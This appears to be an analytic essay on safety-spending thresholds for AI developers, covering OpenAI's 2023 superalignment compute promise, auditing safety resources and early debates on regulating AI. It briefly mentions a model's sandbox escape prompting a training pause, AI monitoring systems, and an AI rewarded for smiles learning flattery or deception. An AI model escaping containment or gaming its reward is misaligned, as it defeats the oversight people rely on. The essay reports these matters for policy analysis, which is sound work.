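There is a good case for exempting small projects from any required share. A five-person team building a tool to sort invoices can't sensibly assign a third of its staff to studying superintelligence. Lawmakers already make such distinctions. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require regular outside audits only of frontier developers, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

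Small projects can be risky too. Yudkowsky gave the example of Eurisko, an early AI program that could improve its own rules. He thought its creator, Douglas Lenat, had taken a tiny but real risk by switching it on, because nothing in the program could have guided it if it had begun a hard takeoff. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists wrote a paper to rule out a very small chance of igniting the atmosphere.

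Yudkowsky's remedy required so few resources that almost any project could adopt it. A self-improving program would count its improvements. If it normally made 1,000 a day, it would save its work, shut down and page the programmers once it made 50,000 within 24 hours. It would check the count after every improvement, since a great deal could happen in an hour. The counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, but Yudkowsky estimated that it offered 90% of the possible functionality for 10% of the effort. A small project could therefore be exempt from spending a third of its budget on safety and still be expected to take basic precautions.

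The required share could rise with a project's compute spending, as income tax rates rise with income. Yudkowsky's standard for companies already took computing power into account. For example, a rule could require nothing on a project's first $10 million of annual compute spending, 10% on the part between $10 million and $1 billion, and 30% on anything above that. A project that spends $100 million on compute would owe $9 million for safety, or 9%. One that spends $10 billion would owe about $2.8 billion, or 28%.

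Applying the higher rate only to spending above each limit avoids a sudden jump in what a project owes for safety. Suppose a project owed 10% of its compute spending if it spent $1 billion or less, but 30% of the whole amount if it spent more. The amount it owed would triple from $100 million to $300 million as its spending passed $1 billion. Many projects would keep their spending just below the limit or move some of their chips to a subsidiary. The rule should therefore count a parent company and its subsidiaries together.

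Compute is still an imperfect measure of danger. Better methods let developers build the same abilities with fewer chips, so an exemption that is safe one year may not be the next. According to the Center for AI Safety, Chinese companies often reproduce American models' abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A small project that distills a leading model could acquire dangerous abilities while its compute spending stayed below every limit. The threshold should therefore also rise when a model passes a given level on tests of dangerous abilities, even if its developer is small, poor or a charity.

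## What happened when OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power?

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer known to have promised a definite share of its compute to safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the promise on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They thought AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade. Nobody knew how to control such a system, because existing training methods depend on people being able to judge a model's work. The two men would lead a new team, called Superalignment, that aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

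The plan needed a great deal of compute. The team would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. To test its methods, the team would, among other things, deliberately train misaligned models and check whether it could catch the worst of them. OpenAI could then use vast amounts of compute to run this automated researcher, which would do much of the remaining work.

For this purpose OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike posted at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

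### What the wording left open

Read literally, the promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which might include chips it had reserved but not yet received. Buying more chips later would not increase the amount promised to safety. Many readers missed this. The South China Morning Post described the promise as covering a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which makes the four years the period for acquiring the chips instead of using them. A year later, five US senators referred simply to 20% of the company's "computing resources".

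The schedule was also unclear, even to the team that was supposed to receive the compute. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

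It was also unclear who could use the compute. Sutskever and Leike first mentioned the 20% in the same sentence as the new team. They then called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but wrote that they expected many other teams to contribute. Those teams' work could therefore count if it helped to align superintelligence. But Sutskever and Leike described the new team's work as separate from, and additional to, OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse and bias. The most natural reading is that those efforts did not count toward the 20%.

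### A fixed amount in a growing company

An invented example shows how much these differences matter. A company has enough chips to supply 100 units of compute in a year, and it promises 20% of that compute to safety. Its capacity then triples each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. This growth is slower than the doubling every six months that Gan assumes.

If the company treats the promise as 20 units in total and uses 5 a year, safety gets 5% of all compute in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth. The company has then kept its promise, but the safety team has no more compute than in the first year, while the rest of the company has about 28 times as much as it had then.

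| How the company reads the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

If the promise means 20 units every year, safety gets a fifth of the original chips for the whole period. That is four times as much as a fifth of one year's output, but safety's share still falls below 1% by the end. Someone who took the promise to mean 20% of all the company's compute would expect safety to get 40 times as much as it would under the least generous readings.

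Leaving most of the compute to the last year makes some sense. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher before running it at scale, so its need for chips would have grown. But a team also needs compute to build the automated researcher, and it can't plan experiments around chips it may or may not get three years later.

### The team's ten months

In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

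OpenAI gave each team a compute budget, which it revised every quarter. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team got its chips through this ordinary process and received far less than 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute (extra chips for new projects), but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn.

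In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted with other directors to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he formally remained an employee until May 2024. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's formal departure. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

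### How strong is the evidence?

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so. Because their accounts matched, a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. But Kahn published no chip counts or internal budgets, and people close to a team that had just lost its leaders may have judged the company's decisions harshly.

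Five of the sources said that the shortages grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but another said that they had plagued the team from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered mainly from Sutskever's loss of influence. OpenAI was failing to supply the team even while one of the company's founders was leading it if the other source is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a shortage that existed in July could have worsened in December.

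Leike's statement is stronger evidence than any one of the anonymous ones, because he made it under his own name and knew firsthand what his team had asked for. After resigning, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". He mentioned "the past few months", which fits the majority's account of the timing. But in the posts Kahn quotes, he gave no percentage and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise.

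Two years later, a New Yorker investigation of Altman's leadership by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the Superalignment team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation used memos by Sutskever and other OpenAI staff.

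Even with this figure, it is unclear whether OpenAI broke its promise. If it means 1–2% of the company's compute at the time, and total compute had tripled since July 2023, the team was getting the equivalent of 3–6% of the July 2023 total. That is about what a schedule of 5% a year would require. But the team's chips were older and slower, so a simple count of chips would overstate how much compute OpenAI gave it.

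There is good evidence that the team got much less compute than most people expected. The evidence that OpenAI broke the literal promise is weaker, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work on superintelligence can count. But if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later, it could have told the team so. It could also have approved some of the team's requests for extra chips, since it still had nearly the whole amount left to deliver.

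### What OpenAI said about the promise afterwards

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to emphasize testing models under development more than theories about controlling much more powerful ones. As Kahn reports it, their answer did not address the missing compute, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

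OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics still had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Spreading the researchers out could help them influence more models, but it also made the promise harder to track, since there was no longer one team whose chips anyone could count.

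Many of the researchers soon left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of human-level or more capable AI fell from about 30 to 16 that year (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The loss would also have made the promised compute less valuable. If safety research followed the equation for software progress that Tadepalli uses, losing that many people would cut its output by about 29%, and the remaining 16 would need more than twice as much compute to make up the difference.

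In a July 2024 letter, published on Senator Schatz's website (2024), the five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI still planned to honour the promise. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing power safety research was actually getting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He gave no figure for the compute safety work had received so far. He also said OpenAI had never meant the promise for a single team.

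Altman described the promise more broadly in a post the next day, which NDTV reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

Altman's version differs from the 2023 announcement in two ways. It omits the words "secured to date", so the base sounds like all of OpenAI's compute, which would make the promise far larger. It also counts "safety efforts across the entire company", which would include moderation, misuse detection and tests of products already on sale, and this makes the promise much easier to meet. The 2023 text supports Kwon's point about a single team, but it doesn't support counting all safety work, because Sutskever and Leike explicitly treated the safety of current products as separate.

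OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published before an AI summit in Paris, covers outside testing, security, safety reports on new models and a $10 million research fund that OpenAI supports with other companies. It does not mention the 20% promise. OpenAI wrote it to report on commitments made at earlier summits, so the omission doesn't prove that the company had dropped the promise. But 19 months into the four-year period, the update was an obvious place to report how much of the promised computing power had gone to safety work.

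### What developers have committed to since

In August 2026 OpenAI used the 20% figure for safety again, this time for the compute overhead of its new monitoring. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20% of the compute used by the monitored work, not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that use little compute check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents for investigation. If the monitored work took 30% of a company's compute, the monitoring would add 6% to the company's total, making up a little under 6% of the new total. Constantin reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the extra compute.

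OpenAI has also begun to make commitments about the pace of development. In August, it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Besides the sandbox escape, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability as a second reason for the pause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman said the company had always planned to act if capabilities outstripped safety, and would do so alone until the industry agreed on standards.

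In September 2026 OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions this pause and proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal is an outcome commitment and doesn't set a share of spending or compute for safety. Outsiders can notice a pause more easily than a change in a quarterly chip budget, but a pause is temporary, and a company can devote the same share of its resources to safety afterward as it did before.

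OpenAI and its non-profit foundation have also pledged money for work outside the company. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for independent research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away at least $1 billion in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, will lead its work on "AI resilience", which includes model safety, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 the non-profit gave out $7.6 million, including $950,000 for superalignment research at Berkeley. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation set no time frame for its larger pledge of $25 billion,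 which is the same gap as in the promise of compute.

Altman also pledged in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. Two months later the company let in four outside groups, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge.

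No other leading developer is known to have promised a specific share for safety. Anthropic's measured share was 6% of research compute for 13–20 July 2026, but the company has not promised to maintain it. In October, Anthropic promised some of its stock to a fund for the public benefit. If shareholders approve, the fund will receive 5%, plus another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set level. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) names the labour market as one of the fund's areas of focus, and none of the money is reserved for safety. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for internal controls, a team to oversee them and an outside auditor, but sets no minimum share for safety.

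### What the promise needed

OpenAI could have removed most of the uncertainty with a few more sentences. The right-hand column below shows one possible version, with invented numbers.

| Element | OpenAI's wording in 2023 | A clearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date" | All compute the company uses in each quarter, adjusted for the speed of the chips |
| Schedule | "Over the next four years" | 2% in the first year, rising to 5% by the third |
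| Owner | A new team, with many others contributing | One executive who can assign chips to listed research projects |
| Reporting | None | Public figures every quarter |
| Consequence | None | No new frontier training run until safety has received the missing compute |

A company may only accept a percentage of all future compute if it is much lower than 20%, but the lower percentage can still provide as much compute. In the invented example, 2% of each year's capacity adds up to 80 units over four years, the same as 20% of the original chips over that period, though 2% would have sounded much less impressive. Most of those 80 units would arrive in the last year, so a company that expects to need large experiments early should also promise a minimum number of units.

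Starting with a smaller share also deals with the practical objection that a team of 25 might not have been able to make good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips straight away. The refused requests show only that the team could have used more than it was getting.

The person responsible for a safety compute commitment needs the authority to assign the chips. Superalignment's leaders had to ask other executives for compute, and the team's position depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. If the promise had given a particular office the right to assign the safety compute, whoever held that office after Sutskever could have used that right. The commitment should also list which research counts toward the quota, so that the person responsible can't fill it with product moderation.

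Regular reporting would have been easy for OpenAI, because it already revised its compute budgets every quarter. By the end of 2023, outsiders could have seen whether the company was following a schedule of 20% a year, 5% a year or something slower. Anthropic's July figure suggests that a developer can publish the share of its resources that goes to safety without revealing technical secrets, although outsiders would still need some way to check it.

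The consequence has to grow with the company. Suppose the company in the example gives safety nothing in the first year, when it owes 5 units, and repays those 5 units in the fourth. The repayment takes only 0.2% of the fourth year's compute, so the company gains by delaying. If it had to repay the missed share instead, it would owe 5% of the fourth year's compute, or 135 units.

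## Can outsiders check or enforce a safety threshold?

A safety threshold can bind a company only if outsiders can find out how much the company puts into safety. At present they can do this only roughly, because developers publish few figures on safety staff, compute or spending. Independent estimates differ several-fold, largely because they count different kinds of work.

### How much do developers put into safety?

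Glass.ai's staff count, still the widest, put safety staff at a little over 3% of employees at four leading developers. Olson (2026) used this outside data in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* because the companies would not give their own numbers. According to Mint, which ran the same column, Glass.ai looked for people who align models with human values, keep them secure or stop them from driving users into psychosis. The count could miss employees whose online profiles don't describe their work, but even if it found only half of the safety staff, the true share would be about 7%.

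A narrower definition of safety staff gives far smaller numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety researchers and OpenAI has 15, based partly on what each organisation publishes. Glass.ai found 254 safety staff at those two companies and xAI combined. Some of the gap may reflect xAI's staff and new hires, but much of it probably comes from Glass.ai counting moderators, security engineers and others whom the narrower analysis leaves out.

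The companies could settle the matter by disclosing their own figures, but few have. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Even those people work on the safety of current products, for example by blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how many people were in them.

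Outsiders can count papers more easily than safety staff. The institute's list of safety research from January 2023 to May 2026 has 46 entries for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, nine for Meta and four for Alibaba. It has none for xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. The list covers only work that could plausibly help to avert large-scale risks, and it gives no totals for other research, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of a company's research goes to safety. It also misses safety work that doesn't lead to papers, such as that of the ten or more people at Z.ai.

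*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research (2025)* lets outsiders calculate the share of papers on generative AI that concern safety. Companies produced 1,272 such papers between January 2020 and March 2025, and 255 of them (20%) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 14% for universities. The count divides credit for joint papers among the institutions. The category is broad because it includes reliability, which any company that sells software has commercial reasons to improve.

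Safety could account for 20% of a company's published papers but only 3% of its staff, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose a company writes 100 papers, ten of them on safety, and releases them all, so that safety's share is 10%. If the company then keeps 70 of its capability papers secret because of competition, safety's share of the published papers rises to a third, even though the company has done no more safety work. *Real-World Gaps* reports that DeepMind's output of generative AI papers declined between 2020 and 2024, so this is a real concern.

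Small samples are another problem. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title, which doesn't always show what a study was for. The OpenAI posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one changes that year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. The analysis smooths the results over time, which hides such jumps but adds no information.

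The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which put safety at 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. The company itself decided which work counted as safety, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation, and one week may not be typical.

Money is the resource least visible to outsiders. No leading developer has published a safety budget, and Anthropic's prospectus did not include one. The grants companies announce are small and go to outside recipients. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year for safety research. A company could double such a fund without changing what it spends on the safety of its own models.

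| Resource | Best available figure | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 373 of more than 11,000 at four developers | Glass.ai's search of public profiles and other online sources | Profiles don't show how people spend their time |
| Papers | 20% of companies' generative AI papers | Count by topic, adjusted for shared authorship | Companies keep much capability research secret |
| Compute | 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute | The company's own sorting of one week's use | Outsiders can't check it |
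| Money | None | Only grants to outsiders are public | Internal spending is missing |

For the AI Safety Index, seven experts grade companies on practices such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers, but none of the index's 37 indicators measures the share of resources that goes to safety. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between two companies comes from the experts' judgement. Still, the grades include information that a percentage would miss, since a company with a large safety budget but no procedure for stopping a dangerous release would do badly.

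### Deciding what counts as safety work

Most disagreements about these figures concern work with more than one use, such as training a model to follow instructions. Developers commonly do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of the model's answers. The Future of Life Institute's survey listed this training as an example of "immediate product safety". A company that took the label literally could count much of the work of making its chatbot useful as safety work.

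Security work is just as hard to classify. According to the institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Testing a model for this ability is safety research, because the developer needs to know how dangerous the model is. But the same test also lets software makers repair the flaws and shows potential customers what the model can do.

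An outsider could judge what counts as safety work by its purpose, subject or effect. Sorting by purpose is easy to abuse because the company states the purpose itself. A list of approved subjects is harder to abuse, but somebody has to keep it up to date, and researchers may word their project descriptions to fit it. Sorting by effect, as Dean and Larsen do, removes most of the incentive to relabel projects, but the effects may not appear for years. For example, a study of how a model stores facts might look like pure safety research until another team uses it to train a better model.

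Companies could report a range instead of a single number. If 6% of a company's compute goes to work that is plainly about safety and another 15% to work that serves both safety and capabilities, its safety share is between 6% and 21%. A threshold would then have to specify which end of the range it applies to. Using the lower end gives companies no reason to relabel mixed work, but it might discourage mixed projects that would do a lot for safety, such as making models more honest.

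Relabelling is easier to detect by comparing reports over time than by reading a single one. If a company's reported share rises from 6% to 20% in a quarter while hardly any people or chips have moved, the company must have relabelled some projects. Regulators could require the company to recalculate earlier figures whenever it changes a definition, as companies often must when they change their accounting methods. This wouldn't help with the first report, which could already use a generous definition.

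### What could an auditor check?

An auditor with access to a company's records could measure safety's share of its resources much more accurately than public estimates do. Auditors are most familiar with budgets. They can use payroll, contracts and invoices to check whether the company paid for what it reported, and they have long experience of finding invented expenses. Internal prices would be harder to check. Suppose safety research uses 60 of a company's 1,000 research chips. If the company charges its safety team three times as much per chip as everyone else, safety's share of compute spending rises from 6% to 16%. An auditor can prevent this by insisting on one price for the same kind of chip, but invoices don't show whether the experiments run on those chips were about safety.

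**Compute logs** record which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Gan cites research showing that outsiders can detect and measure compute, that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running it. Telling safety research from capability research is harder because both may involve training the same kind of model on the same machines.

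An auditor could check a company's claim by sampling its records. Suppose she picks 400 chip-hours at random from a quarter's logs and finds that 80 went to safety research. Her estimate is 20%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, which would cast doubt on a claim of 25%. But if another 40 of the sampled chip-hours went to jobs that could reasonably be classified as safety or not, the share could be anything from 20% to 30%, before the margin of error. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but not the ten-point range caused by disagreement over classification.

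The result of an audit also depends on the period it covers. A company might give safety 33% of its compute in one week of a quarter and 4% in the other 12. Its average would be about 6%, but a report covering only the first of these would suggest that it had met a one-third threshold. Auditors should therefore choose the period themselves or use the whole quarter. They should also adjust for the age of the chips, since OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly had the company's oldest hardware. Even perfect logs can't show whether a safety job was worth running, so a company could meet its quota by repeating an old experiment many times.

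An auditor could look for chips missing from the logs by comparing the logs with purchase records, cloud contracts and electricity use. A project might be able to hide a few hundred chips, but hiding a large data centre would be much harder because builders, suppliers and the electricity company would all know about it.

**Staff time** is the hardest of the three to verify. Employees fill in their own timesheets, and a manager who needs a higher safety share can suggest what to write. An auditor can compare the timesheets with code changes, meeting records and the experiments each person started. She can also interview staff in private, which may reveal that someone listed as a safety researcher has spent two months fixing a product launch. The records would still miss work that people hand to AI agents, unless the auditor connects each agent's work to the person and project behind it.

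Private interviews work only if employees can speak without fear. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta protect whistleblowers better, and criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. A rule on the share of resources that goes to safety would need to override such agreements for anyone talking to an auditor.

Auditors also need freedom to publish, because an audit is of little use to the public if the company can block the verdict. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators may publish their own tests of released models but need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a release. It pointed out that the evaluator METR had published after such a review and had said the company's redactions did not change its conclusions. Google DeepMind said it has the final say over what its reports include about outside tests. Companies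 have legitimate secrets to protect, but an auditor can say whether a company met its safety share without revealing them.

An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to accept a generous definition of safety, because it wants to be hired again. To weaken that incentive, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* covers third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices, and the same auditors could plausibly also check the share of resources that goes to safety. A combined audit would be cheaper than two separate ones and harder to deceive, since an auditor who sees what a safety team has found can better judge whether the team had the resources the company claims.

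### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on regulation

Even a perfect audit changes little if companies face no consequences for failing it. In May 2003, Hibbard and Yudkowsky debated whether the law could make companies build safe AI.

Hibbard expected the most dangerous AIs to run on wealthy organisations' $5 billion computers, not on researchers' $5,000 desktops. He thought companies would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued political and military power. Well-meaning researchers couldn't prevent this, because these organisations would hire them, buy their discoveries or read about them in journals. He thought only a strong public movement could force wealthy organisations to protect everybody's interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it. He compared this to the regulation of unsafe cars, household chemicals and pollution.

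Yudkowsky replied the next day that people should worry more about mistakes than about greed. He thought anyone trying to build an AI that served only one company's profits had not understood the problem and might accidentally destroy the world, including the company. His answer on whether Friendly AI could be enforced on someone who opposed it was "No way. Not a chance."

He also rejected the idea that government workers could look at an AI's design and tell whether it was safe. Lawmakers therefore can't write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and is also simple enough for a court to verify that a company obeyed it.

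Hibbard answered that government workers already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. He had claimed that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" without a broad political movement that succeeded in democratic elections, but not that regulating AI would be simple.

SIAI then asked him for a draft of an enforceable regulation, and he supplied one with a clarification. The form of regulation he defended concerns an AI's reinforcement values, meaning whatever its training rewards. He wanted training to reward human happiness, which he thought machines could soon learn to recognise in people's faces, voices and body language. He preferred this to a goal such as universal altruism because an AI can't understand the term "universal altruism" until it has learned a great deal, and it needs some values to guide that learning.

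An inspector could read the training code and confirm that it rewards signs of happiness, as Hibbard proposed. But that wouldn't guarantee safety, because an AI rewarded for smiles may learn to produce them by flattery, drugs or deception. Hibbard expected the AI's learning to turn these simple signs into a model of long-term human happiness. Safety depends on this happening, and he may have been right about some systems, but an inspector couldn't confirm it by reading the code.

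On 26 May Hibbard answered a longer list of objections. One was that officials wouldn't understand the designs. He replied that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, as they do with other dangerous technologies. Another was that outlaws would overtake law-abiding projects. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers, experts and network connections, while cooperating projects could draw on the resources of large companies and the state. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies, being richer, would build safe AI first. He admitted that regulation could not guarantee a good outcome, but he thought that banning AI was impossible and that leaving it unregulated was almost certain to end badly.

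Hibbard's best answer is to make designers prove their systems safe, because officials then don't need to be cleverer than the designers. But this assumes that some designers can provide such a proof. If none can, regulators must either reject every design, which amounts to the ban Hibbard considered impossible, or accept weaker evidence that doesn't guarantee safety.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the main disagreement was about how quickly AI would advance. Regulators can't do much about an AI that goes from harmless to superhuman in an afternoon. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and a rapid rise in intelligence. Development so far has been gradual enough for governments to react, which supports his view, and the leading models belong to very rich organisations, as he predicted. Experience has also supported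 Yudkowsky's doubts about inspection. Nuclear inspectors can rely on well-understood physics, but nobody can yet read a trained model's goals from its billions of numbers, not even the people who trained it.

### Would a spending rule escape the objection?

A spending threshold avoids much of Yudkowsky's dilemma because it doesn't offer the guarantee. A court can decide whether a company spent a third of its research budget on safety without knowing anything about its AI's goals.

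| Rule | Could a court check it? | Would obeying it guarantee a safe AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI must be Friendly | No | Yes, by definition |
| Training must reward human happiness | Partly, by reading the training code | No |
| A third of the research budget must go to safety | Mostly, with an audit and a definition of safety | No |
| The company must hire an outside auditor | Yes | No |

A safety threshold still requires some of the judgement that Yudkowsky thought officials couldn't make, because somebody must decide which projects are safety research. But that is much easier than deciding whether an AI is safe. An independent expert can usually tell that a study tries to detect hidden goals in a model without knowing whether it will succeed. Tax authorities make similar decisions when they judge whether a company's work qualifies for a research credit. They get some cases wrong, and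 companies exploit unclear ones, but the credits work well enough for governments to keep them.

Yudkowsky's point about unwilling people is harder to answer, because executives who think safety research is a waste of money could obey a one-third rule and report accurate numbers while giving the safety team weak managers, old chips and harmless topics. thezvi concludes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that determined people can game any rule, so a company also needs a strong safety culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in October 2026, argued that culture matters more than specific rules or new laws.

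That argument overlooks disagreement within companies. Many of their researchers want to work on safety but can't get the resources, as Superalignment's requests for chips illustrate. A spending rule can stop a reluctant executive from refusing them chips, even if it can't make him care about safety. Yudkowsky is right that it's hopeless to force somebody to understand a difficult subject, but requiring a company to fund employees who already want to study it is an ordinary use of law.

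Requiring companies to spend a third of their research budget on safety will achieve most at those that have capable safety researchers but too little money for them, and least at those with neither the researchers nor the interest. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI suddenly had to meet this requirement, it would first struggle to hire enough safety researchers and then be strongly tempted to relabel other work as safety.

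Meeting a spending threshold does not guarantee that a model is safe, so lawmakers should not accept it in place of tests. A company that has met the threshold might argue that it has done its duty and should be free to release its model. A court could easily find that argument attractive, since the company's spending is the only evidence it fully understands. The law should state that meeting the threshold is no defence if a model causes harm.

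### What present rules require

Governments have so far set no such threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Three sets of rules cover related matters, but none includes a minimum share of staff, money or compute.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an enforceable threshold. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. These are nearly all the resources that a safety share could measure, but what counts as "appropriate" depends on the risks of the particular model. That flexibility is sensible for a code that covers many kinds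 of companies, but it means that a regulator who thinks 3% is too little cannot cite a required minimum. Signing is voluntary, though it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include how the company uses outside assessors and how it makes sure that staff follow its procedures. The law lets each company set the size of its safety budget. But a developer that wrote "20% of our research compute" into its framework would have a legal duty to provide it, a duty OpenAI did not have in 2023. This duty would be limited, because the developer could change its framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

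The penalties are also small compared with the cost of meeting a threshold. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a $10 billion research budget, raising safety's share from 6% to one third would mean moving about $2.7 billion a year. If a future law required this but kept California's maximum fine, a single fine would be less than a two-thousandth of that amount. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $1 billion for a company with $35 billion in revenue. That is still less than half the amount moved, and a company that expects to escape detection half the time would discount it further. A company would find it harder to treat an order to stop training until it had made up the shortfall as a business expense.

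President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord deals with how companies organise safety work rather than the resources they give it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control they agreed to. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently, and a board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

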